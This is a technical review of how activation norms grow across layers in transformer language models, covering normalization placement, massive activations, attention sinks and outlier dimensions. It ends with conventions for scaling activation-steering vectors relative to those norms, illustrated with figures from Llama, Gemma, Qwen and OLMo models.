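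*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the range of layers it analysed, the activation norm grew by 7.7 percent per layer in Gemma 2 2B, 11.1 percent in GPT-2 small and 32.6 percent in Qwen3 8B. If the Qwen rate held across all 36 layers of that model, the norm would grow almost 20,000-fold, compared with 90- to 192-fold in other Qwen models. A growth rate measured over some of a network's layers is therefore a poor estimate of the rate over the rest.

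### Normalization placement and the size of contributions

How a norm grows depends on whether the contributions keep pace with the stream:

| Length of each contribution | Direction | Norm after n contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | At right angles to the stream | Proportional to √n |
| Constant | Along the stream | Proportional to n |
| Constant fraction of the stream | At a constant angle | Exponential in n |

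An untrained model that normalizes before each branch roughly matches the first row. Papers on training usually report the variance of the stream's entries, which is proportional to the squared norm when the entries have zero mean. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) shows that this variance increases linearly with depth at the start of training, so the norm grows as the square root of depth.

Kim and colleagues followed the variance during training in models with 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters, each trained on 30 billion tokens. In the pre-norm models, the roughly linear increase turned into an exponential one as training went on. Normalizing after the addition kept the variance almost constant. Peri-LN, the arrangement in Gemma 2, fell in between. Their theory for Peri-LN is short. If every normalized output has about the same variance β, then

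Var(h(l+1)) ≈ Var(h(l)) + β

and the variance grows linearly.

Gemma 2 27B does not follow this formula. If variance grew linearly, the norm would grow by a factor of about √(46/13) ≈ 1.9 between layer 12 and the last layer, but Hollowell's figures give a factor of 13. The formula assumes that β is constant, but the learned gains can give each contribution a different length. In Kim and colleagues' models, the gains started near 1 and gradually changed with depth. When the researchers held the gains at 1, the deeper layers contributed less relative to the stream.

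Like Gemma 3 12B, the model needs large gains to reach its norms. Between layers 43 and 45, four branch outputs increase the stream's norm by 17,800, so at least one of them must have a norm of 4,450 or more, which requires a gain above 65. *Zero-centered Re-parameterization of LayerNorm* (Liu, Costello and Costello, 2025) reports mean gains as high as about 300 in Gemma 3, but between 0 and 1 in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi-4. Its plot includes the normalizations of branch inputs, so the largest gain may not be on an output. In an experiment in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), removing Gemma 3's post-branch normalization made the stream collapse, which suggests that the output gains account for much of its scale.

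Liu and colleagues suspect that Gemma's training applied weight decay to the weight matrices but not to the gains, so the gains grew because the matrices could not. They did not reproduce such gains in an experiment. If they are right, two models with the same architecture could need different steering coefficients because their training recipes differed.

### Why late layers often change the stream little

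In a pre-norm model, the effect of a small change in a layer's input is

∂h(l+1)/∂h(l) = I + J(l)

where the identity matrix I stands for the stream passing through unchanged and J(l) for the branch's response. Normalization puts ‖h‖ in the denominator of J(l). If the stream grows faster than the branch outputs, J(l) shrinks and the layer comes close to passing its input through unaltered.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that many deep layers contribute little because activation variance grows with depth. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance in a pre-norm model grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, the final output's sensitivity to the first layer stays below a fixed constant however many layers the model has, so the deepest layers must be close to the identity.

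In this theory, exponential growth is only an upper bound. The formula in their proof adds an amount proportional to σ to the variance σ² at each layer, so σ, and with it the norm, grows by a roughly constant amount per layer. The theory also treats the weights as independent random numbers of similar size at every layer, whereas GPT-2 XL's effective weights increase with depth. Even under exponential growth, late layers lose influence only if their contributions grow more slowly than the stream, as Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. In that model, the norm of the contributions relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

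Sun and colleagues measured the practical effect by removing one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and testing accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing a layer after about the 18th often made little difference, while removing an early one greatly reduced accuracy. BERT-Large, which normalizes after the residual addition, showed the opposite pattern on a different test. Two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalization placement reproduced the contrast, which makes the placement a likely cause.

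Late layers can still affect the answer. Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B and found that skipping one in the second half barely changed what the later layers computed, but changed the final token probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another. A multiple-choice score could easily miss these adjustments, since it changes only when a different option scores highest.

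To limit this growth, Sun and colleagues multiply the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. In a 130-million-parameter model, this cut the last layer's variance from as much as 175 to about 25, reducing the norm by a factor of about 2.6. In a one-billion-parameter model, it improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.02 to 15.71. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the scaling did not increase the use of late layers on any of three diagnostics. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which compared methods at a shared learning rate, models with either this scaling or Peri-LN got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm models kept improving up to 256. Slowing norm growth evidently does not guarantee that a model uses its depth better.

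### Dilution and amplification of an early edit

Suppose a researcher adds a vector αv at an early layer. The vector stays in the running sum, but it becomes smaller relative to the stream as the stream grows, an effect called dilution. The edit also changes the outputs of later branches, and these changes can amplify it, turn it in another direction or cancel it.

If the stream grows by a factor g per layer and the total change grows by a factor a, then a change that starts at a fraction c of the stream's length has, after n layers, a relative size of

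c · (a/g)ⁿ

Pure dilution is the case a = 1. With GPT-2 XL's growth rate, a change that starts at 10 percent of the stream would develop as follows over 48 layers:

| Growth of the change per layer | Final relative size |
|---|---|
| −5% | 0.1% |
| 0% (pure dilution) | 1.2% |
| 4.5% | 10% |
| 6% | 20% |

A difference of a few percentage points in how the later layers respond therefore has as large an effect as the dilution. Real responses also vary by layer and direction, so no single value of a describes a whole network.

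A follow-up experiment on GPT-2 XL gives some support to dilution. The experimenter let each layer read only the contributions of the most recent k layers. When k was very small, the loss was nearly 9. It fell towards the normal 3.14 as k grew, most steeply between k = 10 and k = 25, so older contributions seem to matter less. The test somewhat exaggerates this effect, because setting k to 25 leaves the first 25 layers of the network unaffected.

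Later layers can also undo an edit. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added vectors to the stream and measured the length of the resulting change along the injected direction, which decayed exponentially over the following layers. Dilution would not have reduced this absolute length, so the later layers must have written against the injected vector. The paper gives two explanations for why injections at late layers failed to affect the output. The more convincing one is that too few layers remain to process a late injection. The other is this recovery, but recovery should weaken early injections more, because more layers follow them.

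*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found a similar correction in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps. After an edit at layer 6, probes that estimated the current step from the activations gave almost normal readings by the final blocks, but edits aimed at extreme values left a lasting difference. Large edits may be harder to correct partly because normalized branches have a limited response. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the added vector grows in proportion to α, while the later layers' response stays bounded.

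An early edit can work even if little of its original direction survives. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared steering vectors trained separately at different layers for reasoning. The vectors performed similarly, but the change an early vector caused in later layers was nearly orthogonal to the vectors learned for those layers. The early vectors therefore seem to rely on the network transforming them. Training could also have made some of them longer to offset dilution, so similar performance does not mean that vectors of equal length would work equally well.

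Edits in the last layers are diluted the least, but they have fewer layers left to turn them into a change of behaviour. In Gemma 2 27B, the stream grows 46-fold after layer 0 but only 2.2-fold after layer 31. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier tokens had hardly any effect on later tokens. A steering vector added only to the prompt may therefore need to be added before the model's middle layers, while one added at every generated token can act directly on each prediction.

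A layer that is too early may not yet represent the concept in a useful form. Hollowell ranked all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary by how strongly each emotion vector pointed to them. The emotion's own word had a median rank of about 23,700 at layer 22 and about 5,400 at layer 23. This shows that the same construction can produce quite different vectors at neighbouring layers, but it does not identify the best layer for steering, because Hollowell did not steer the model. A fair comparison of layers requires scaling the coefficient to each layer's norm and then measuring the behaviour.

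### Models with several parallel streams

Some newer models replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, an arrangement called hyper-connections. *mHC-lite* (2026) describes how each layer combines the streams into one input for its branch, distributes the branch's output among them, and mixes the streams with one another. In the version called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, the mixing matrix has no negative entries, and each row and column sums to 1. Applying any number of such matrices cannot increase the streams' combined norm. The norm can still grow with depth, as it does in an ordinary model, because each layer adds its branch's output to the streams.

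Take two streams and a mixing matrix that keeps 90 percent of each and passes 10 percent to the other. A vector of length 10 added to the first stream becomes 9 in the first and 1 in the second after one step, and the total stays at 10. If the next branch reads only the second stream, it receives a tenth of the edit. In general, if a branch reads stream i with weight pᵢ, the edit's relative size is

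|pᵢ α| · ‖v‖ / ‖p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ‖

where x₁ to xₙ are the streams. A large edit to a stream with a read weight of zero has no immediate effect.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that the streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, mix only slightly, with some variation by depth. An edit can therefore remain mostly in one stream for many layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) disabled and restored individual streams in a smaller model and found that some were redundant and others had unequal influence. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) also found nearly independent streams in its fine-tuned models. It found little sign that one stream dominated, and a stream's importance changed with the prompt. For these models, a steering study needs the norm of each stream at each layer and the weights that the next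 branch uses to read the streams.

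## Massive activations and the first token

In an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's activation norm is about 300 times that of the other tokens. Nearly all of this norm comes from a few extreme values, called massive activations. They distort the average norm, which researchers often use to choose the strength of an intervention. Language models also have outlier dimensions, which are entries of the residual stream that are large at many or all token positions. These increase the norm of every activation and can make the activations for unrelated texts look almost identical.

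### Extreme values at a few positions

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. When Llama 2 7B was run on short sentences, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a middle layer were massive. In one case the largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The massive values in this model always fell in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first period or newline.

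The first two values probably belong to one token and the other two to another, because both pairs have a ratio of about 1.7. On their own, the first two give their token a norm of

√(2,622² + 1,547²) ≈ 3,044

If the ordinary entries follow a bell curve with a median magnitude of 0.2, an ordinary token's vector in this 4,096-dimensional model has a norm of about 19. The vector for the token with the massive activations then has a norm roughly 160 times as large.

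Massive activations appear in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2 they occur only at the first token. In Mistral 7B they also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

Setting these values to zero in the layer where they first appear in Llama 2 7B made perplexity infinite and lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no damage. Replacing the massive values with their averages over other texts lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The model therefore depends on these values, but they act like a constant term and contain almost no information about the text.

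### Attention sinks

An attention branch consists of several heads. Each head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of every token so far, converts the results into weights, and uses them to add up the tokens' value vectors. The weights must sum to 1, even when no token is relevant to the head. In many models, the weight then goes to an attention sink, a token that receives attention without contributing content.

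Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, attention concentrates on these tokens from layer 3 on, immediately after the massive activations appear. The tokens add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position.

Normalization helps to explain the connection. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm scales the example token to a length of √4,096 = 64. Its two massive entries become about 55 and 33 in size, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Later branches therefore receive practically the same vector from every such token, whatever the word. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where the activations of these tokens point in nearly identical directions once the massive values have appeared. A nearly constant input produces a nearly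 constant key, which a head can easily learn to match with its queries.

### How a model produces them

In Llama and Qwen models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations mainly to one or two early MLPs. These MLPs multiply two linear functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For an affected dimension k, the output is approximately

λₖ · (s · x)² = λₖ · d · cos²θ

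Here x is the normalized input, whose length is √d, s is a trigger direction of length 1, and θ is the angle between them. λₖ is a constant that is unusually large for the affected dimensions. For a randomly oriented input, cos²θ averages 1/d, and the output is about λₖ. For an input that points exactly along s, the output is d times as large (4,096 times in Llama 2 7B). The affected dimensions share nearly the same trigger direction, so they become massive together and in fixed proportions.

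The first token reaches the trigger direction so reliably because it attends only to itself, which reduces the attention branch to the same linear map in every prompt. In tests of every vocabulary item at position 0 in seven models, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the items developed massive activations. Periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by writing values of the same size and opposite sign, which matches the fall in the position-0 norm in the last layers of GPT-2 XL.

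Other work from 2026 also points to a single early location but describes the trigger differently. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes the sudden appearance of massive activations to the RMSNorm and MLP weights of one layer, which it finds across model families. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that massive activations appear once a single entry of the MLP's input passes a threshold. It also reports that an explanation from earlier in the year holds for only a few models. The two descriptions are compatible if the trigger direction lies mostly along one dimension.

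### Designs and training choices that change them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters, most of them on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in these selected results measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change from the baseline | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
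| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of branch outputs | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A gate on each attention head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| No training loss on early positions (below 1,024) | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

Normalizing the branch outputs made the massive activations much smaller but left the attention sinks almost unchanged, so a model can have sinks without massive activations. The gate reduced both. It multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current token, so the head can contribute almost nothing without attending to a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) had already found no attention sinks in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

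The models in the last two rows have the same architecture as the baseline, but their largest activations are about three and ten times as large. Architecture alone therefore does not determine the norm of the first token's activation.

A remedy that works in one family can also fail in another. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key and value as an explicit constant, and the massive activations disappeared. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the reduction in GPT-2, but in a one-billion-parameter Llama model the largest activation was 1,416 without the extra key and value and 1,512 with them.

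### The first token in sixteen models

For each of sixteen models, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* gives the ratio of the norm at position 0 to a reference, at the layer where that ratio is highest.

| Model | Peak ratio | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 309.7 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 202.7 | 2 |
| Pythia 410M | 42.1 | 9 |
| Pythia 1B | 35.3 | 6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24.6 | 5 |
| Pythia 160M | 18.4 | 4 |
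| Gemma 3 12B | 11.0 | 7 |
| Pythia 70M | 10.0 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 5.7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 4.5 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 3.9 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.5 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.4 | 7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.7 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.5 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.5 | 1 |

The paper does not define the reference for the ratio. The ratio is 1.00 in a randomly initialized Gemma 3 4B, which fits a comparison with the other tokens in the same layer. If the reference is an average that includes position 0, the large ratios understate the difference between the first token and the others. In a 512-token passage, the longest in the study, a first token with a norm 784 times that of the others would have a ratio of only 310.

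The low values for OLMo 2 agree with the training experiments, since OLMo 2 normalizes its branch outputs. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in an earlier OLMo 7B but none in OLMo 2 7B. The two generations differ in other ways, so comparing them is not a controlled test of the normalization.

Gemma 3 12B also normalizes its branch outputs, and its activations can be large despite its ratio of 11. According to Owen and colleagues, the largest values in Gemma 3 exceed the range of float16. In several Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, these values keep growing with depth. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, they also occur at ordinary words in the middle of a text, such as "polished" and "cold", so excluding position 0 does not remove all of them.

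Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had massive activations only when the input began with the special start token. Gemma 3 had them either way, but they were much smaller without it. Omitting the token can therefore greatly change the norms measured in the same model, and it also made every Gemma model's predictions worse.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in models combining ordinary and linear attention, sink tokens rank lower and less consistently by magnitude, and the token with the largest value changes more often between neighbouring layers. This makes sinks harder to identify by size, and a rule that drops the token with the largest norm could exclude different tokens at different layers.

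### Removing Gemma 3's normalizations

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* mainly measures how similar a model's activations are from layer to layer. A positive score means the activations are more similar than they would be if each layer's output were unrelated to the others'. Fifteen of the sixteen models score between about +21 and +44 percent, but Gemma 3 12B scores −17 percent. The paper averages activations over all tokens in a passage, so a few very long activations can dominate the average. Dividing each token's activation by its length before averaging raised Gemma's score to +34 percent.

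In trained Gemma 3 models, one test removed the post-branch normalization and another removed the normalization of queries and keys, both without retraining.

| Model | Unchanged | Without post-branch normalization | Without query-key normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.2% | +48.1% | −60.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −17.0% | +47.6% | −46.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −8.3% | +47.5% | −65.7% |

The highest possible score is about 49 percent, so without post-branch normalization the structure of the activations barely differs between layers. Removing the query-key normalization made the anomaly much stronger, which suggests that this normalization limits it. These scores measure similarity between layers, so they do not show how the norm at position 0 changed. The weights had also adapted to the normalizations during training, and a trained model can depend on a component that did not cause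 the anomaly.

The researchers do not consider the anomaly purely architectural, because it did not appear in a randomly initialized Gemma 3 4B, which scored about +44 percent, or in the 270-million-parameter versions they trained on a few hundred million tokens, which all scored about +41 percent. They suggest that the anomaly depends on scale, long training or later changes to the released models.

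In the small trained models, the peak position-0 ratio was 1.5 with all normalizations and 5.5 without the post-branch normalization. That agrees with the seven-billion-parameter experiments, where normalizing branch outputs limited the massive activations.

### Mean and median norms

Suppose that a prompt has 100 tokens. Ninety-nine have a norm of 8, close to the typical value in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and the first is 310 times as long, with a norm of 2,480. The median is 8, but the mean is

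(99 · 8 + 2,480) / 100 ≈ 33

To add a vector half as long as a typical activation, a researcher would choose a length of 4 based on the median norm but about 16 based on the mean. The second vector is four times as long as intended and twice as long as an ordinary token's activation. Taking the root mean square of the norms is even worse, giving about 248.

If the first token is r times as long as the others in a prompt of n tokens, then

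mean / median = 1 + (r − 1) / n

With r = 310, the mean is too large by a factor of 32 for a 10-token prompt and 1.3 for a 1,000-token prompt. The error also differs between models. With a 100-token prompt and the peak ratios in the table, the mean is too large by a factor of 4.1 in Llama 3.1 8B, 3.0 in Mistral 7B and 1.1 in Gemma 3 12B, but by only 0.5% in OLMo 2 7B. Someone who set strengths from the mean would steer Llama about four times as hard as OLMo 2, and could mistake the result for a difference in how the models respond.

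The median avoids this problem as long as most tokens lack massive activations. Leaving out position 0 is enough for Llama 2 13B but not for Llama 2 7B, where the first period or newline also has massive activations.

Massive activations can also affect the steering vector. Suppose a researcher computes a difference of means over all positions, using 50-token prompts in one set and 100-token prompts in the other. The first token contributes 2,480/50 = 49.6 to one average and 2,480/100 = 24.8 to the other. If its activation is the same in every prompt, the difference contains a vector of length 24.8, three times the norm of an ordinary token, that reflects only prompt length.

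### Interventions that touch position 0

A vector of length 4, added at right angles, turns an activation of length 8 by 27 degrees but one of length 2,480 by only 0.09 degrees. Adding the same vector at every token therefore leaves the first token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B practically unchanged at a layer with massive activations. In OLMo 2 7B, the first token's activation is at most 1.5 times as long as the others, so if the others had length 8, the vector would turn it by at least 18 degrees. Attention can carry that change to later tokens. Steering at all positions is therefore a somewhat different experiment in the two models.

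An added vector can disrupt the first token more easily before its massive activations appear, when its norm is still ordinary. According to the formula for the early MLP, rotating a normalized input that is aligned with the trigger direction by 60 degrees would reduce the massive values by three quarters. Scaling each addition to the token's own norm is also risky, because at half the norm the first token would receive a vector of length 1,240, which could alter the keys and values that all later tokens use.

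The damage from losing the massive values varies widely. Owen and colleagues set them to zero in many models, with the start token included, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

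The study found no reliable way to predict which models would break. The three Gemma 3 models share a design, but only the 4B version was badly affected.

Patching position 0 changes nothing if both prompts begin with the same start token, because the activations there are identical. This null result therefore provides no evidence about what the position does. If only one run includes the start token by mistake, position 1 in that run corresponds to position 0 in the other. Copying the activation from position 1 into position 0 can then overwrite the sink with an ordinary activation, which may cause the same kind of damage as zeroing.

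### Dimensions that are large at every token

A massive activation is a single number at one position, whereas an outlier dimension is large across much of the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6 percent of the tokens, in over 90 of 100 texts. Llama 2 7B had 10 such dimensions and Llama 2 13B had 25. None of them contained the massive activations.

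*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that, in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions exceeded 6 on at least one token in a large batch of text. The paper investigates why the large values fall in particular dimensions, even though rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's output unchanged.

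They ruled out LayerNorm and found strong evidence against limited numerical precision as the cause. A model trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the branches performed as well as one without it, and the unusually large entries appeared only in the coordinates used inside the branches, not in the stream. They suspect the Adam optimizer, which scales the training update for each weight separately, but do not consider this proved. A rotation preserves lengths, so spreading the large values over many dimensions would not reduce the norms.

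To see what a large shared component does to these measurements, suppose that every activation consists of a common vector of length A and a token-specific part of length B, all at right angles to one another. Every activation then has length √(A² + B²), and the cosine similarity between any two of them is

A² / (A² + B²)

A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. If A is three times B, even unrelated tokens have a similarity of 0.9.

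Gemma 3 1B is an extreme case. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) ran twelve models on 20 neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." and "Paris is the capital of France." At layer 9 of the base Gemma 3 1B, the average similarity between sentences was 0.997. At the layer chosen for each model, the lowest average was 0.491, in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

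Jeong also computed vectors for 21 emotion categories in each model, measured the cosine distances between them and correlated these distances across models. The instruction-tuned models of the other five families agreed well, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. The base Gemma model's correlations with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version, were only 0.18 to 0.25. Jeong treats these low correlations as unreliable rather than as evidence that Gemma represents emotions differently. Linearly rescaling each model's distances cannot fix this, because it leaves the correlations unchanged.

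The high similarity does not fully explain the low correlations, because Jeong subtracted the average over all emotions from each vector, which removes anything the vectors have in common. But variation in a very large dimension would remain. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the largest massive activation has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, while an ordinary entry is about 0.2 in size. Numerical error is another possible cause. Jeong ran all the models in float16, and the base Gemma model returned invalid numbers from about layer 12 onward. Layer 9 still gave valid numbers, but Jeong cannot tell how much of the similarity comes from the limited precision.

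If a shared vector accounts for all of the 0.997 similarity, it is about 18 times as long as the part of the activation that differs between sentences. An addition half as long as the full activation is then about 9 times as long as that part. At Mistral's similarity of 0.491, the same relative strength gives an addition only 0.7 times as long as that part. The learned gains in the next normalization can reduce this difference by shrinking the shared dimensions, but a large shared component may be one reason why Gemma 3 tolerates only small relative strengths.

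## Strength as a fraction of the activation norm

The relative strength of a steering edit is the length of the added vector divided by a typical activation norm at the same layer:

c = ‖αv‖ / m = |α| · ‖v‖ / m

Here m is the reference norm, the mean or median activation norm at one layer of one model. If v has length 1, the raw coefficient is α = c · m. A relative strength of c = 0.2 then means adding a vector of length 1.6 at layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B, but about 12,200 at layer 23 of Gemma 3 12B. Rescaling a whole model scales the added vector and the activations by the same factor, so c stays the same.

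The same ratio has several names and symbols. *Rule vs. Consequence* calls it the perturbation ratio. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), a study of making models switch languages, writes it as ρ. *How Far Can You Steer?* writes it as η, and uses m for the average length of the steering vectors and r for the activation norm.

### Four conventions

Researchers apply the idea in at least four ways. In the formulas below, v̂ is the steering vector divided by its own length.

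The simplest convention uses one reference norm per layer, so every token receives the same vector, c · m · v̂. With m = 8 and c = 0.2, that vector has length 1.6, which is 27 percent of an activation of length 6 but only 13 percent of one of length 12. Because the vector never changes, a researcher can also store it in the model's weights, as a constant added to the output of the layer's MLP. (This doesn't work directly in Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, which normalize the MLP's output, constant included, before adding it to the stream.)

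Another option is to scale the vector to each token's own norm:

h ← h + c · ‖h‖ · v̂

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sets the steering vector's norm to the same fraction c of every token's activation norm, and tests values of c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The researcher doesn't need a reference norm with this rule, but the first token can receive an enormous vector at layers with massive activations.

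A third convention keeps the difference of means at its natural length and measures strength in multiples of that length. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses it to steer a Qwen model that judges earthquake damage from photographs. The steering vector is the average activation for frightening pictures minus the average for neutral ones. At the three layers concerned, this difference had a norm of 33 to 59, while the activation norm was about 244 to 391. The researchers kept the natural length because a vector as long as a full activation would have been about seven times as long as the difference, and they expected that to produce garbled text. This is a good argument against c = 1, but it does not favour either unit, since the strength they chose, half of the difference, equals a relative strength of about 0.07.

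The natural length accounts for much of the difference in scale between models. It also reflects the distance between the model's activations on the two sets of prompts, so a coefficient of 1 adds a longer vector for a strongly represented concept than for a weakly represented one. Srivastav uses a similar unit, the average distance between two languages along the steering direction, and also reports ρ.

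The last convention divides the reference norm by the square root of the width d and adds a vector at many layers, each with its own m:

h ← h + k · (m / √d) · v̂

The norm is divided by √d because a typical activation has a component of about ‖h‖/√d along a random direction, so k = 1 adds roughly as much as an activation would have there by chance. However, steering directions are not random, and activations can vary much more along them. Within one model, √d is constant, so k = 1 adds the same fraction of the norm at each layer, which is 1.6 percent at a width of 4,096. Between models, the fraction changes with width, and k = 1 adds 3.1 percent at a width of 1,024 but 1.1 percent at 8,192.

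These small additions accumulate. Suppose the same direction is added at 16 layers and later layers neither amplify nor cancel it. At a width of 4,096, the total reaches 25 percent of the activation norm if the norm stays constant, or about 14 percent if the norm grows by 9 percent per layer.

### Converting between them

Take a layer with a width of 4,096 and a reference norm of 8, close to the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and suppose that the difference of means has length 2. A researcher adds a vector of length 1.6 in its direction. Each convention describes this edit with a different number:

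| Convention | Vector added | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient, unit vector | α · v̂ | 1.6 |
| Raw coefficient, difference of means | α · v | 0.8 |
| Fraction of the reference norm | c · m · v̂ | 0.2 |
| Fraction of the token's own norm | c · ‖h‖ · v̂ | 0.2 |
| Multiple of m/√d | k · (m/√d) · v̂ | 12.8 |

The fourth row is exact only for tokens whose norm is 8. At layer 23 of Gemma 3 12B, the same relative strength of 0.2 corresponds to a coefficient of about 12,200 on a unit vector. It also corresponds to k = 12.4, because Gemma's width is 3,840. The coefficient on the difference of means would stay at 0.8 only if the norm of that difference were again a quarter of the reference norm.

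Converting a published coefficient requires the length of the vector it multiplies, and papers can be unclear about that length. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steers with directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many candidate features, each with its own direction. The coefficients range from 8 to 14 in a Llama model and from 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The paper attributes most of this gap to the lengths of the directions, which are fixed at 1 in one autoencoder and vary in the other. But its formula divides each direction by its length before multiplying by the coefficient, so the coefficient equals the length of the added vector in both models. If the code follows the formula, the gap must have another cause, and Gemma's larger activation norms are the obvious candidate.

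### Measuring the reference norm

The reference norm should describe the activations that the edit will change, so the calibration text should resemble the experiment's prompts and use the same chat format and start token. If the experiment adds the vector only at the last prompt token, the norm should come from that token, as in Lim and colleagues' measurements. If it adds the vector throughout the answer, the calibration text should include generated answers. Hollowell's averages, which start at the 50th token, suit long passages but may not fit the start of a prompt.

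Researchers should leave out position 0 and use the median, or at least check that it agrees with the mean, since the first token alone can make the mean several times larger. They should also compute the norm of each activation before averaging, because averaging the activations first cancels the parts that differ between tokens and gives a smaller number. If activations consist of a shared vector and a varying part orthogonal to it, the norm of the average is √s times the typical norm, where s is the average cosine similarity between activations. With the similarities that Jeong measured, this would make the reference norm 30 percent too small in Mistral 7B and less than 1 percent too small in Gemma 3 1B. This difference alone would introduce an error of about 40 percent into a comparison of the two models.

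The hook that measures the norm must read the stream at the point where the edit happens. Hollowell and *How Far Can You Steer?* use the output of a whole layer, after both branches are added. An error of one layer matters little in the middle of most networks, where norms grow by perhaps 5 to 10 percent per layer, but it can matter a lot near the end. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found a norm of about 75 at layer 22 of a two-billion-parameter model and about 188 at layer 24, an increase of 58 percent per layer.

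It is easy to be off by one layer because Hugging Face's list of hidden states begins with the embeddings. Entry 23 is the output of layer 22 if layers are numbered from 0. The last entry has usually passed through the final normalization, so its norm doesn't measure the length of the residual stream.

The reference norm should come from the unedited model. This makes little difference for a single edit, because adding a vector with c = 0.2 at right angles to the activation lengthens the activation by only 2 percent. But if a researcher steers in the same direction at many layers and measures each norm after the previous edits, each norm would be slightly larger than the one before, and the steering strengths would increase with it.

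### Number formats

The calibration should also run in the same number format as the experiment. Float16's maximum of 65,504 applies to individual numbers, so a vector with a norm of 60,000 fits. Computing that norm in float16 can still overflow, because the square of any entry of 256 or more exceeds that maximum. Converting the activations to float32 before computing the norm avoids the problem.

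Hollowell found that float16 produced invalid numbers in the residual stream of Gemma 2 27B at layer 31. The mean norm there was only 19,400, and a vector with that norm cannot contain an entry above float16's maximum of 65,504. The overflow probably happened at a token with massive activations or inside a branch, so a moderate reference norm does not guarantee that float16 is safe.

Hollowell switched to bfloat16, which rounds more coarsely in exchange for covering numbers up to about 10³⁸. A check on 40 stories per emotion compared the emotion vectors with float32 versions. The lowest cosine similarity was 0.9998, or an angle of about one degree. Changing hardware caused deviations of a similar size. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this check supports the vectors' directions but doesn't test their norms.

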